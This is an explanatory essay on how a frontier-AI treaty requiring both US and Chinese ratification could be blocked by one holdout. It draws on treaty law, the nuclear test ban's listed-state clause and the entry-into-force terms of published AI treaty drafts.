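# Holdout risk when an AI treaty's entry into force depends on the United States and China

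## How a treaty takes effect and how one state can hold it up

Holdout risk is the risk that a treaty never takes effect because a state whose consent it requires withholds that consent. The problem is familiar from arms control and environmental diplomacy, and it also arises for any treaty on frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. Such a treaty could impose no duties on anyone until both the United States and China have joined. Either country could then keep every other state's promises from taking legal effect by not joining.

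That power comes from the ordinary law of treaties, which states codified in the United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969).

### From negotiation to entry into force

The states negotiating a multilateral treaty first settle its wording and adopt the text, either by the consent of all of them or, at an international conference, by a two-thirds vote of those present. Adoption does not oblige any state to carry out the treaty's main terms.

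States then sign the treaty. A signature can fully bind a state if the negotiators agreed that it should, but in most large treaties it signals support and is subject to ratification. Even then, Article 18 of the Vienna Convention requires a signatory to refrain from acts that "would defeat the object and purpose" of the treaty until it makes clear that it does not intend to join, which it can do with a statement. How much this would require of a signatory to an AI treaty is debatable. If the treaty capped the size of training runs, a government that rushed through a run far above the cap before the treaty took effect would have a weak defense, while one that continued its existing practice would probably not be in breach.

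Ratification is a state's formal consent to the treaty's obligations. After getting any approval its constitution requires, the state deposits an instrument of ratification with the depositary, the office that keeps the treaty's records, which is often the UN Secretary-General. The state may attach a reservation, which excludes or modifies some terms for that state alone.

Even then the state may owe very little. The Vienna Convention distinguishes a "contracting State", which has consented to be bound by the treaty, from a "party", for which the treaty is also in force. According to the commentary on the UN Watercourses Convention's *Article 36*, contracting states become parties only once enough of them have consented to meet the treaty's own condition. The treaty then enters into force, meaning it begins to bind the states that have ratified it.

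Article 18 also forbids a state that has ratified to undermine the treaty while it waits for the treaty to take effect, but only "provided that such entry into force is not unduly delayed". The article does not define undue delay, so a long enough holdout might release the early ratifiers from this limited duty. Under Article 28, a treaty does not normally apply to acts completed before it took effect for the state concerned. An AI treaty would therefore not cover a training run finished during the wait unless its drafters provided otherwise, although it could still cover the continued operation of the resulting model.

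Under Article 25 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, states may provisionally apply all or part of a treaty before it enters into force, if the treaty allows this or the negotiating states agree to it. Unless the states have agreed otherwise, any of them can end provisional application for itself by giving notice that it does not intend to become a party.

The Council of Europe's framework convention on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law shows how long a treaty can take to move from signature to entry into force. It opened for signature in September 2024, and its signatories include the European Union, the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and Japan. To enter into force, it needs five ratifications, at least three of them from Council of Europe member states. By September 2026, only the European Union had ratified, according to the Hungarian business outlet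 Portfolio's *Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (2026). *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, an entry in the Dutch government's treaty database, Verdragenbank, dates that ratification to 15 May 2026. The United States had signed without ratifying, but no single state was blocking the convention, since any other eligible ratifier could take its place in the count. Portfolio attributed the delay partly to domestic procedure and partly to governments' caution about the conference of the parties, which would interpret the convention and monitor its implementation once it was in force. Governments had already gained a reputational benefit from signing, with little burden.

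### The condition is the negotiators' choice

Under Article 24 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a treaty enters into force "in such manner and upon such date as it may ..." or as the negotiating states agree. Otherwise, it enters into force only once every negotiating state has consented to be bound. This default would let any one of them block the treaty. The United Nations handbook on final clauses (2003), a guide to the procedural articles at the end of treaties, records that the default has never applied to a treaty deposited with the Secretary-General, because universal participation is so hard to achieve.

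A minimum participation rule sets the condition that ratifications must meet before a treaty takes effect. *Endogenous Minimum Participation in International Environmental Agreements* (2015), an experimental study, reports that almost all environmental treaties have such a rule, but that little is known about how well it promotes cooperation. The rule operates from the day the states adopt the text, so the depositary has to apply it before the rest of the treaty is in force.

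The main kinds, with examples from the United Nations handbook, are these:

- A number of states. The Rome Statute of the International Criminal Court required 60 ratifications.
- A share of some quantity. The Kyoto Protocol on climate change required ratification by industrialised countries that had produced at least 55 per cent of that group's carbon dioxide emissions in 1990, alongside a count of 55 parties.
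- A list of names. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty requires all 44 states in its Annex 2.
- A mixture. The Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer required 11 ratifications, representing two-thirds of estimated world consumption of the controlled substances in 1986, and could not take effect before 1 January 1989.

Entry into force can depend on which states ratify. The statutes of an international centre for genetic engineering required 24 states, including the country hosting the centre. Under a 1984 protocol on air pollution in Europe, only ratifications from within its European area counted toward entry into force, so those of Canada and the United States, which both ratified before it took effect, did not count.

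A listed-state clause, which requires ratification by particular named states, gives each of them a veto. A treaty can also create a veto by requiring that the ratifying states together hold a minimum share of some total, such as emissions. If that minimum is a fraction *t*, any state that holds more than 1 − *t* can block the treaty alone. Under Kyoto's rule that meant more than 45 per cent of the industrialised countries' emissions, and under Montreal's more than a third of consumption of the controlled substances. Smaller states can also block in combination. If two states together hold enough to block and one refuses for good, the treaty cannot take effect without the other. An AI treaty with a threshold in compute, the processing power used to train and run AI systems, could therefore give a large power a veto without naming it.

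Some environmental and disarmament treaties enter into force only after certain categories of state have joined. The usual reason, according to the United Nations handbook, is to include from the start states with large interests in the subject, the main funders, or those on whom implementation depends. The handbook also notes that this requirement normally delays entry into force.

### Holdouts and free riders

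A holdout is a state that withholds a ratification the treaty needs to take effect. Some holdouts want the treaty and are bargaining over what they will get in return for joining; others do not want it at all. A free rider stays outside the treaty and benefits from the restraint of those inside, but the treaty can take effect without it. Under Article 34 of the Vienna Convention, the treaty creates no obligations for the free rider without its consent.

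Suppose states A, B and C can each restrain some dangerous activity. A state that does so loses 5 but gives each of the three states, itself included, a benefit of 3. No state would act alone, because it would lose 5 and gain only 3. If all three act, each gains 9 and loses 5, leaving it 4 better off.

Suppose first that any two ratifications bring the treaty into force. A and B ratify, and each has a net gain of 1 (6 minus 5). C stays out and gets the full 6. Joining would reduce C's gain to 4, so C has no reason to join and remains a free rider.

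If the clause names all three states, there is no treaty without C and everyone gets 0, so C does better by ratifying. Carraro, Marchiori and Oreffice (2009), in *Endogenous minimum participation in international environmental treaties*, asked why countries that know they will be tempted to free-ride nonetheless "tie their hands" in this way. In this example, they do so because the rule stops all three from free-riding, and each ends up with 4.

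C's ratification is now worth 4 to A and 4 to B. C can therefore become a bargaining holdout by announcing that it will not ratify without compensation. Any total below 8 leaves A and B better off than with no treaty.

Suppose instead that C would lose 20 from restraint, because its leaders think their security depends on the activity, and that the other numbers stay the same. Full participation would then leave C 11 worse off, but A and B would give up at most 8 between them to bring it in. C's refusal is sincere in this case, because A and B would not offer enough to make up its loss.

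| Cost of restraint to C | Any two ratifications suffice | All three must ratify |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | A and B get 1 each; C stays out and gets 6 | All get 4, before any payment that C extracts |
| 20 | A and B get 1 each; C stays out and gets 6 | No treaty; all get 0 |

C's motives do not affect A and B under the count, since each gets 1 either way, but under the list their outcome depends on those motives, which they cannot observe. They see only that C has not deposited its instrument of ratification, and a C whose true cost is 5 has good reason to claim that it is 20. At an intermediate cost of 12, C would lose 3 from the treaty as written but would accept it for a payment of 4, and it is hard to say whether such a state is refusing or bargaining.

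A state's failure to ratify a treaty has different legal effects depending on the treaty's entry-into-force clause. The UN treaty on marine life in the high seas required ratification by any 60 states. Morocco and Sierra Leone became the 60th and 61st to ratify in September 2025, which allowed the treaty to take effect the following January, as AZERTAC's *UN ‘high seas’ treaty clears ratification threshold* reported. States that had not ratified by then could not stop it and were not bound by it. If the treaty had required ratification by a particular one of those states, it could not have taken effect until that state ratified.

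A two-power clause is a listed-state clause that names the United States and China, so either state can keep the treaty from taking effect by not ratifying it. The treaty is at most as likely to take effect as the less willing of the two is to ratify, and it is less likely than that if their reasons for refusing are unrelated.

The example assumes that restraint by A and B benefits them even without C, which may not be true for AI. If C could use their restraint to overtake them, the gain of 1 might become a loss, and A and B would have good reason not to be bound until C had accepted the same obligations.

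### Why the United States and China

That worry is strongest between these two governments. According to Stanford's AI Index for 2026, cited by Lee and Hedlin in *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA*, American developers released 59 notable models in the previous year and British developers released one. A treaty without the United States would leave out a very large part of what it was supposed to govern. China is the rival Washington measures itself against. In November 2026 the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said that American laboratories had to keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. He also thought China was probably many years behind in chips, and the Commerce Department had just tightened the limits on Chinese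 access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese entities rent in data centres abroad. Bessent is a party to the contest, so his estimate of China's lag deserves some caution, but his remarks show how an American government would look at a treaty that restrained its own laboratories and left China's free.

The United States and China are each gathering their own partners. In July 2026 the Chinese foreign minister signed the agreement founding a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, according to *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. Reuters' *Twenty-nine countries sign agreement to establish global AI cooperation body* listed Russia and Brazil among the founders, but not the United States. In November the United States and nine partners, not including China, signed a declaration on securing AI supply chains. VOA's *US,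 nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026) also reported that a planned mechanism for the United States and China to notify each other of serious AI incidents was not yet working.

The two leaders agreed at Shenzhen that month that humans must stay involved in military decisions that use AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* noted that no written statement released after the talks included the agreement, and the Vienna Convention covers only written agreements. President Trump has also said he opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. The two countries are still far from both ratifying a treaty.

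Drafters who eventually want both the United States and China in the treaty have four options. They can write a two-power clause, under which no state's obligations begin until both have ratified. This protects each power from having to restrain itself alone, but lets either one block the treaty for everyone. They can require only a small number of ratifications and bind early ratifiers at once, accepting that the United States, China or both may free-ride for years. They can wait for the two powers to reach their own agreement before opening a wider treaty to other states (bilateral-first sequencing). Or they can bring the treaty into force early but attach a reciprocal condition to its most demanding terms, so that a state's duty to limit its own frontier AI begins only when its rival joins, or lapses if the rival stops complying.

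## What the listed-state clause did to the nuclear test ban treaty

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT) prohibits every nuclear explosion, whatever its size or purpose. It opened for signature on 24 September 1996, and 179 states have ratified it. It is still not in force, because its listed-state clause requires ratification by 44 named states and nine of them have not ratified. The United States and China are among the nine, so the treaty is the nearest precedent for a clause that makes entry into force depend on those two countries.

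### Article XIV and the 44 states

Under Article XIV, the treaty enters into force 180 days after all the states listed in Annex 2 have deposited their instruments of ratification. The article also set a minimum wait of two years after the treaty opened for signature, which ended in September 1998.

The negotiators used two tests to choose the states in Annex 2. A state had to have been a member of the Conference on Disarmament, the Geneva body that negotiated the treaty, on 18 June 1996 and to have formally taken part in that year's session. It also had to appear in the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) table of power reactors (April 1996) or of research reactors (December 1995), because reactors were a rough sign of nuclear capability. *Unfinished Business* (Johnson, 2009), a history of the negotiations, explains that the test of formal participation kept out Yugoslavia and Iraq.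 The United States did not want Saddam Hussein to gain leverage by threatening not to ratify.

| Position in September 2026 | States in Annex 2 |
|---|---|
| Ratified (35) | Algeria, Argentina, Australia, Austria, Bangladesh, Belgium, Brazil, Bulgaria, Canada, Chile, Colombia, Finland, France, Germany, Hungary, Indonesia, Italy, Japan, Mexico, Netherlands, Norway, Peru, Poland, Romania, Slovakia, South Africa, South Korea, Spain, Sweden, Switzerland, Turkey, Ukraine, United Kingdom, Viet Nam, Zaire (now the Democratic Republic of the Congo) |
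| Signed but not ratified (5) | China, Egypt, Iran, Israel, United States |
| Signed, ratification revoked (1) | Russia |
| Not signed (3) | India, North Korea, Pakistan |

The ratifying states cannot use the treaty's own procedures to shorten this list. Article VII, which the Acronym Institute's *The Treaty Provisions* reproduces, allows amendments only after the treaty enters into force. Article XV forbids reservations to the articles and annexes, so a reluctant state cannot join while exempting itself from any of them.

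### Who wanted the list

Johnson spent four years as a test-ban campaigner at Greenpeace, then reported on the talks from Geneva for a group of arms-control organisations. She later interviewed several of the chief negotiators. She found that delegations paid little attention to entry into force until the spring of 1996. They assumed it would be easy to settle at the end, as it had been for the Chemical Weapons Convention, which required ratification by any 65 states.

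The dispute centred on eight states. Five were the nuclear-weapon states recognised by the Non-Proliferation Treaty (the United States, Russia, the United Kingdom, France and China), and three were states with nuclear capabilities that had stayed outside the treaty (India, Israel and Pakistan). The NPT's other members had already promised not to acquire nuclear weapons, so a test ban added little to their obligations.

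China, Russia and the United Kingdom insisted that the treaty bind all eight nuclear-capable states from the start. The British ambassador, Michael Weston, argued that requiring only a set number of ratifications offered "no guarantee of adherence" by the countries that mattered. By Johnson's account, China did not want India to become a serious nuclear competitor, and Russia wanted to be sure that China would join. Pakistan backed a strict clause because it would cover India. Egypt and several other Arab states backed one because it would cover Israel. The United States wanted all five recognised powers to ratify but was willing to go ahead without India, Israel and Pakistan, and France adopted that position in 1996.

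In March 1996 the British delegation suggested a formula that covered only the five recognised nuclear powers and India, Israel and Pakistan. China, India and Israel objected to being singled out, while Japan and South Africa feared that the formula would give the last three a recognised nuclear status. A longer list met these complaints by placing the eight among dozens of other states, though few doubted that the clause was still aimed at the eight. The Indian magazine Frontline later called the clause a device that came out of "backroom manoeuvres".

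The longer list also gave a veto to 36 states that were not its main targets. Three of them, Egypt, Iran and North Korea, are among the nine listed states whose ratifications are now missing.

Delegations had other conditions to choose from, and most of these would have denied any one state a permanent veto.

| Proposal | Condition for entry into force | Could one state block it for good? |
|---|---|---|
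| Sweden, 1993 | 40 ratifications, including the five recognised nuclear powers | Yes, any of the five |
| Japan; Australia and Indonesia | Any 30 ratifications; any 60 | No |
| United States | A list, which a conference of ratifying states could waive after two years if the five had ratified | Yes, any of the five |
| Australia, drawing on Latin America's nuclear-weapon-free zone | A list, which each ratifying state could waive for itself | No |
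| Austria, 1995 | A list, with a conference after two years at which ratifying states could apply the treaty provisionally | Full entry into force only |
| Iran, 1996 | 65 of the 68 states on an IAEA list | No, four would have to refuse |
| The chair, June 1996 | A list for five years; after that, any 75 ratifications, subject to a two-thirds vote if a ratifying state asked for a conference | No |
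| India, August 1996 | Any 65 ratifications | No |

The chair, Dutch ambassador Jaap Ramaker, had put a stricter clause in his first full draft on 28 May. It required ratification by the 37 states that were to host certain monitoring facilities. Ramaker later said he had meant it as a placeholder, to push delegations to find something better. Russia said it was satisfied with the clause and called it final, and China and Pakistan endorsed it. When Ramaker offered the staged version in June, China, Russia, Pakistan and the United Kingdom rejected it.

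Johnson concludes that China, Russia and the United Kingdom would each have accepted a softer clause, but her evidence is suggestive rather than strong. On Russia, she relies on a former American official who recalled a memo from Moscow proposing that the five recognised nuclear powers sign a treaty among themselves if the Geneva talks failed. On China, she notes that its ambassador described other issues as make-or-break but never this one. However, senior Dutch officials told her that Russia and China had both threatened to reject any draft without a strict clause. Ramaker could not tell whether they meant it, and he feared that a refusal would force the talks to start over.

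### India's objection, and how the text survived it

India had called for a halt to nuclear testing as early as 1954. By 1996 it was arguing that a ban without a timetable for disarmament would freeze the existing nuclear powers' advantage. In January it proposed that the treaty take effect only after all its parties had committed to eliminating nuclear weapons within ten years. The recognised nuclear powers were never going to accept that, and many delegations took it to mean that India was preparing to refuse to sign.

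The clause gave India a second grievance. Its ambassador, Arundhati Ghose, told the conference on 20 June that India would accept no language affecting its "sovereign right to decide" whether to join. According to the *History of the Treaty* published by the UN's disarmament office (UNODA), India also considered the provision unprecedented in multilateral practice and contrary to customary international law. The legal argument was weak, since a listed-state clause imposes no obligation on a state that declines to ratify, and Ramaker put assurances to that effect on the record. The complaint had more force politically, because the clause would make India answerable for the failure of a treaty it had already said it would not join. In July Ghose said that countries insisting on India's inclusion "did not want the Treaty to enter into force".

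India tried to get off the May list on 26 June by withdrawing its monitoring facilities. At a meeting that evening, Weston reportedly described India as "wriggling on the end of a hook". After President Clinton and Prime Minister John Major held talks at a summit in Lyon, London instructed Weston to be more flexible, but the instructions reached him too late. On 28 June Ramaker issued a text with the present list of 44. He had changed the criterion from monitoring stations to reactors, so India could not get off the list by withdrawing an offer of facilities.

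The United States then urged other governments to treat the text as final because it feared the whole treaty would collapse. But it agreed to reopen the inspection rules to satisfy China. Parts of the Indian press concluded that a recognised nuclear power could get changes that India could not.

The Conference on Disarmament works by consensus, so India was able to block the text there in August. Belgium had the draft issued as an official conference document, and Australia used that document to put the treaty before the UN General Assembly, where no state has a veto. The resolution had 127 co-sponsors, and the Assembly adopted the treaty on 10 September by 158 votes to 3, with 5 abstentions. India, Bhutan and Libya voted against. The adopted text still contained Article XIV, so India could still prevent the treaty from entering into force.

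### The deadlock since 1996

India and Pakistan both tested nuclear weapons in May 1998. The United States had signed the treaty on the first day, but in October 1999 the Senate rejected ratification by 51 votes to 48, when approval needed a two-thirds majority. The short, partisan debate centred on doubts that the country could maintain its warheads without testing and that the unfinished monitoring network would detect cheating, according to *The CTBT, the Global Nuclear Test Moratorium, and New U.S. Threats*, a December 2025 paper by the Arms Control Association, an American group that supports the treaty. Democratic administrations have since favoured ratification, but Republican ones have not, and in 2018 the first Trump administration announced that it would not seek the Senate's approval.

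China has signed the treaty, votes for it at the UN and takes part in the monitoring work. For years its diplomats said that the National People's Congress was still considering the necessary legislation. In 2009 Johnson had the impression, based on the long delay rather than a stated condition, that China was waiting for the United States and perhaps India. Seventeen years later, neither China nor the United States has ratified the treaty.

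Pakistan voted for the treaty in 1996 but said it would not sign until its regional situation allowed, which other governments took to mean until India signed. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, an American advocacy group, described Pakistan's position similarly around 2010. British officials had instead expected a strict clause to reassure Pakistan, which would then sign and leave India isolated. Pakistan could have ratified without risk of being bound before India, because the treaty cannot take effect until both ratify. By 2009, Johnson doubted that Pakistan would join even if India did. An American agreement on civilian nuclear trade with India had angered Pakistan's leaders, and they might now ask for something in return.

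Similar linkages hold up the treaty in the Middle East. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation reported that Egypt and Israel had both tied ratification to a comprehensive regional peace. Johnson thought it unrealistic to expect Egypt or Iran to ratify before Israel did, and she observed that Iran had a partial excuse for its own delay because Israel and the United States had not ratified either.

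Russia ratified in 2000 and revoked its ratification in November 2023, after President Putin pointed to the United States' failure to ratify. It remains a signatory. Of the three powers that insisted on the list, only the United Kingdom now has a ratification in place.

Ratifications from nine listed states are still missing, the same number as at the start of 2009. Indonesia has ratified since then, but Russia has taken its place among the nine. Total ratifications rose from 148 to 179 over the same period without bringing the treaty any closer to entry into force. The United Nations' *Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty* (2026), a depositary notice, dates the latest ratification, by Tonga, to 7 July 2026. The Korea Times' *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* also reported 179 ratifications in September, with nine listed states still missing.

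The treaty has also come under more direct threat. On 30 October 2025 President Trump said he had told his defence department to "start testing our Nuclear Weapons on an equal basis". He then said in a television interview that Russia and China were testing secretly, which both deny. His energy secretary suggested that he meant experiments that stop short of a nuclear explosion, which the treaty permits, but by December the White House had not confirmed this, according to the Arms Control Association. On 31 October the United States cast the only vote against an annual UN resolution supporting the treaty and the halt to testing. Late that year Russia also threatened to resume testing, according to the Korea Times.

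### Why the conferences cannot waive the list

Article XIV sets out what ratifying states can do if the treaty's entry into force is delayed. Once three years had passed since the treaty opened for signature, a majority of them could ask for a conference, and they can do so again in later years. Other signatories may attend as observers. The conference may decide, by consensus, on measures "to accelerate the ratification process", but the article does not give it the power to reduce the number of ratifications needed.

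The negotiators deliberately gave the conference no power to waive the entry-into-force requirement. China, Russia and the United Kingdom still opposed any kind of waiver, so Ramaker revived Canada's proposal, made some months earlier, for a conference without that power. India worried that "measures" might mean sanctions, so Ramaker stated for the record that the term did not refer to compulsory action by the UN Security Council. Some delegates were already calling it a "handwringing conference", according to the Acronym Institute, which Johnson directed.

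At the first conference, held in Vienna in October 1999, the month of the Senate vote, 92 states adopted a declaration. Reaching Critical Will's *CTBT Article XIV Conferences* describes the meetings as occasions for announcing new ratifications and calling on the remaining states to join. There have been fourteen conferences. The Arms Control Association, which strongly supports the treaty, considers them largely a formality.

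The ratifying states could still agree to apply the treaty provisionally. In 2009, Johnson drafted a protocol that would put every article except Article XIV into effect among them. She regarded it as a last resort, to be considered if the holdouts had not been won over by about 2012. The states have not done this, and it would not bind the holdouts. During the negotiations, the United States objected that provisional application would lack full legal force, so a state suspected of cheating could refuse to admit inspectors.

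### What works without entry into force

The signatories began building the treaty's institutions without waiting for all 44 ratifications. In March 1997, after a first meeting had ended without agreement on posts and money, more than 100 of them agreed on a Preparatory Commission in Vienna, with a secretariat and a budget of 28 million dollars for nine months. The commission is now generally known as the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization (CTBTO), but the organisation the treaty describes, with its own governing conference and Executive Council, can begin work only when the treaty enters into force.

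The CTBTO's main task has been the International Monitoring System, a worldwide network that detects explosions underground, underwater and in the atmosphere and samples the air for radioactive material. In early 1997, only 2 per cent of the planned stations for detecting low-frequency sound in the air were in place. By July 2026, the network had 307 certified facilities, according to the CTBTO's *Tonga ratifies CTBT completing treaty universalisation*, or about 90 per cent of the planned total.

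The system was still incomplete in October 2006, but it detected North Korea's first nuclear test. More than 20 stations recorded the explosion, although it was small, and signatories received an automatic preliminary analysis within two hours. Further work narrowed the location to about 880 square kilometres. Two weeks later, a station in northern Canada picked up a radioactive gas characteristic of nuclear fission.

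This work depends on governments continuing to pay for a treaty that is not in force. Japan warned during the negotiations that it would not fund the Preparatory Commission through an unreasonable delay. But the signatories have kept the network growing for nearly thirty years.

The treaty's on-site inspections cannot begin until it enters into force. Under the treaty, if monitoring data pointed to a hidden test, inspectors could visit the area at short notice if at least 30 members of the Executive Council voted for it, but the council does not exist yet. The lack of inspections matters most for very small explosions, which are the hardest to detect from a distance. When President Trump accused Russia and China of secret testing, none of the three countries could call on the treaty's inspectors to settle the matter.

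### Whether the treaty has succeeded anyway

Supporters argue that the treaty has achieved its purpose without entering into force. The Arms Control Association ranks it among the most successful arms control agreements in history, and Peace and Health Blog's *30 years later* (2026) argues that it is functioning because all its signatories comply. States have carried out more than 2,000 nuclear tests since 1945, but fewer than 12 of them in the past thirty years. *Embedding the CTBT in norms law and practice* (Johnson, 2013) reported that no signatory had tested since signing, and North Korea is the only state to have tested this century.

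It is harder to say how much of this restraint is due to the treaty. The Soviet Union announced a moratorium in October 1991 and the United States carried out its last test in September 1992, both before the negotiations began, and American laboratory directors say that they do not need explosions to keep the existing arsenal reliable. These states gave up comparatively little by not testing. The evidence that the treaty made a difference is stronger for China, which kept testing throughout the negotiations. China carried out its last test on 29 July 1996 and began a moratorium the next day, although some delegations had feared that it would go on testing until the treaty took effect.

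The treaty had less success with the states its supporters had aimed the list at. India and Pakistan tested nuclear weapons less than two years after it opened for signature. Both have since observed national moratoria, but either government could end its own.

Signatories have some legal duty to refrain from testing. Article 18 of the Vienna Convention forbids a signatory to defeat a treaty's object and purpose, and in 2016 the five recognised nuclear powers jointly stated that a nuclear test would do so. The Arms Control Association concludes that a new American test would therefore be unlawful. But the United States could argue that its 2018 announcement ended this duty by making clear that it did not intend to join, although it has stayed on the list of signatories. If the treaty were in force, a party would clearly be bound until it withdrew, which would require six months' notice and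 an explanation of the extraordinary events that had jeopardised its supreme interests.

No one can also establish the claim of full compliance while the United States disputes it and inspectors cannot visit the test sites. The halt to testing is a real achievement that survived both the Senate's vote and Russia's reversal, but it is less secure than the legal ban the negotiators set out to create.

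### What carries over to a list of two

Removing the 42 states other than the United States and China from Annex 2 would not by itself have brought the treaty into force, because neither of those two has ratified it. Whether the clause or the states' own unwillingness explains such a deadlock is a separate question.

Article XIV already gave China the protection that a two-power clause would. China could have ratified at any time since 1996 without being bound before the United States. It has not done so, which suggests that this protection may not be enough to get either power to ratify first. A government that ratifies early gives up something it could have bargained with, and it may have to put political effort at home into a treaty that its rival could keep from entering into force.

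An early ratification may not last, either. Russia revoked its ratification after 23 years, and a two-power clause would also leave time for a change of government or a quarrel to undo one ratification before the other arrived. Drafters could limit the wait by putting an expiry date on the list, as Ramaker tried to do in June 1996, or by allowing amendments before entry into force. They could also let signatories set up a secretariat at once.

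A list of two would avoid some of the test ban's problems. Pakistan's rivalry with India could not hold up an AI treaty that listed neither country. A shorter list is also more likely to be fully ratified. If each listed state had an independent 95 per cent chance of ratifying, both states on a list of two would ratify about nine times in ten, while all the states on a list of 44 would do so about once in ten. India's grievance need not recur if the United States and China accept the clause themselves, but it could if other states adopted the clause over the objections of either.

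The test ban also had advantages that an AI treaty may lack. Most of the nuclear powers had stopped testing before they signed, whereas limits on frontier AI would interrupt work that companies in the United States and China are still doing. Seismometers in other countries can record a nuclear explosion but not a training run, so an AI treaty might depend much more on on-site inspections in both countries. These inspections are the one part of the test ban's verification that has never come into operation.

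## Entry-into-force terms in the AI treaty drafts published so far

Researchers and campaigners have published several full drafts of a treaty to limit frontier AI. They have focused mostly on how large a training run may be, who inspects the chips, and what happens to a state that cheats, and much less on how the treaty would take effect. One draft would take effect once any two states ratified it. Two others have no entry-into-force clause, so the default rule in the law of treaties would apply, which could give every negotiating government a veto.

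### Drafts with no entry-into-force clause

The most detailed draft comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American group that expects catastrophe if anyone builds AI far beyond human ability with present methods. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes banning training runs above 10²⁴ floating-point operations (FLOP, arithmetic steps by a computer) and monitoring those above 10²². Training DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the state of the art in August 2025, took about three times the upper limit.

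None of the draft's fifteen articles covers signature, ratification or entry into force, although the last covers duration and withdrawal. Several deadlines still run from the day the agreement takes effect. Parties have 120 days from that date to register every cluster of AI chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, and to move it to a declared site. The first review conference takes place after three years.

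Without an entry-into-force clause, the agreement would need the consent of every state that negotiated it. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) describes the draft as a bilateral agreement between the United States and China that other countries would join later. If only those two negotiated it, the effect would be the same as a clause requiring both to ratify. If thirty states negotiated it, any one of them could block it, and the agreement could fail to enter into force, as the test ban treaty has.

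In their commentary on Article III, Scher and colleagues treat US and Chinese participation as necessary for any agreement to be viable, but their draft articles do not make it a condition for entry into force. This is probably an oversight or a detail left for later, since they offer the text as an illustration and expect governments to negotiate the real one.

*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, which accompanies the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, covers the same fifteen subjects and also lacks an entry-into-force clause. Its drafters admit they are not well versed in international law. They expect the international community to write the final text, so the default rule could cause more harm here than in a bilateral agreement. However, the negotiators would almost certainly add a clause, as negotiators of large treaties normally do.

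The date of entry into force is unusually important in both drafts because the training limits do not apply to runs that finished before it. Any further training of a model that exists on that date counts as "post-training" and is limited to 10²³ FLOP. A government could therefore delay the treaty while its companies trained the largest models they could, then ratify and keep running those models, provided they fell short of superintelligence.

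### Drafts that count ratifications

An older proposal, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap for advanced artificial intelligence* (Miotti, 2023), does have an entry-into-force clause, and it is very easy to meet. The proposed treaty would ban AI systems above 10²⁴ FLOP and regulate those above 10²¹. Under Article XIII, it enters into force 60 days after the second state deposits its ratification. Two is the minimum for a treaty, and the article names no state, so Norway and Chile alone could bring the treaty into force. For each state that joins later, the treaty takes effect on the 30th day after that state deposits its own instrument.

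The United States and China could not block this treaty, and it would not restrain either of them until they chose to join. But it would place a heavy burden on early ratifiers. Article II obliges each party to prohibit the "development, deployment, transfer, possession and use" of systems above the cap, for civilian as well as military purposes. According to Scher and colleagues, companies had trained between 50 and 100 models above that level by mid-2025. A country with no frontier developer of its own would have to stop its people from using American and Chinese systems above the cap, while companies in those two countries kept building them.

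Those early ratifiers would also start without an inspectorate. They would promise to negotiate one in good faith, report their large concentrations of chips, and meet in Geneva at least once a year to review the cap. Miotti's draft is best read as an early template, but it shows that requiring few ratifications is not enough to make early ratification attractive.

The Council of Europe's framework convention on AI, which governments have adopted, also bases its entry into force on the number of ratifications. It takes effect three months after it receives the five ratifications it requires, according to Engadget's *The US, UK, EU and other major nations have signed a landmark global AI treaty* (2024). As of September 2026, only the European Union had ratified it. The convention still needs four more ratifications, and at least three must come from Council member states because the EU is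 not a member.

CADE's *European Union ratifies Council of Europe AI convention* (2026) described the EU as "now formally party" to the convention. That was premature because the convention was not yet in force. Verdragenbank lists no entry-into-force date next to the EU's ratification.

The United States has signed the treaty but not ratified it. It took part in the negotiations as one of the Council of Europe's five observer states, alongside the 46 members, the EU and six other countries. Data Phoenix's *The Council of Europe opened a first ever international legally binding AI safety treaty for signatures* does not list China among the negotiators, and Verdragenbank records no Chinese signature, although any country may join if it accepts the terms. China has instead promoted its own World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization.

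Neither the United States nor China can stop the Council of Europe convention from taking effect. But the convention offers little evidence of how a required number of ratifications would work for a treaty limiting frontier AI, because it requires much less of its parties. Its principles cover transparency, accountability, oversight and non-discrimination, not the size of training runs. A government can therefore ratify it before the United States or China does without giving up a technology that those two countries keep.

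### Vetoes after entry into force

Even if both powers ratified MIRI's agreement, each could still block much of its work. Article III creates an Executive Council whose first members are the United States and China. The council sets policy and the budget, appoints the director of the technical body that runs the agreement, and decides everything by consensus. Short-notice inspections of suspected sites also need consensus, with no exception for sites belonging to a council member. Washington could therefore veto an inspection of an American data centre, and Beijing one of a Chinese data centre. Each would still have its own intelligence services and receive all the information the technical body collected.

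American and Chinese inspectors would also control training in other countries. A training run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP in any party's territory needs written approval from both countries' inspectors at the site, and either side can refuse. If other states brought the agreement into force without China, this approval system would not work unless China sent inspectors under a treaty it had not joined. Early ratifiers would therefore need to change more than the entry-into-force clause to make the draft usable.

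The draft treaty for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* would create a council that could meet without the United States or China. The council has 15 members: the five permanent members of the UN Security Council, which include both countries, and ten elected states. Its quorum is two-thirds, so the ten elected members could meet on their own. Most decisions, including those on inspections, need only a majority. If the draft also had a clause bringing it into force after, say, 30 ratifications, the treaty's institutions could begin work without either country.

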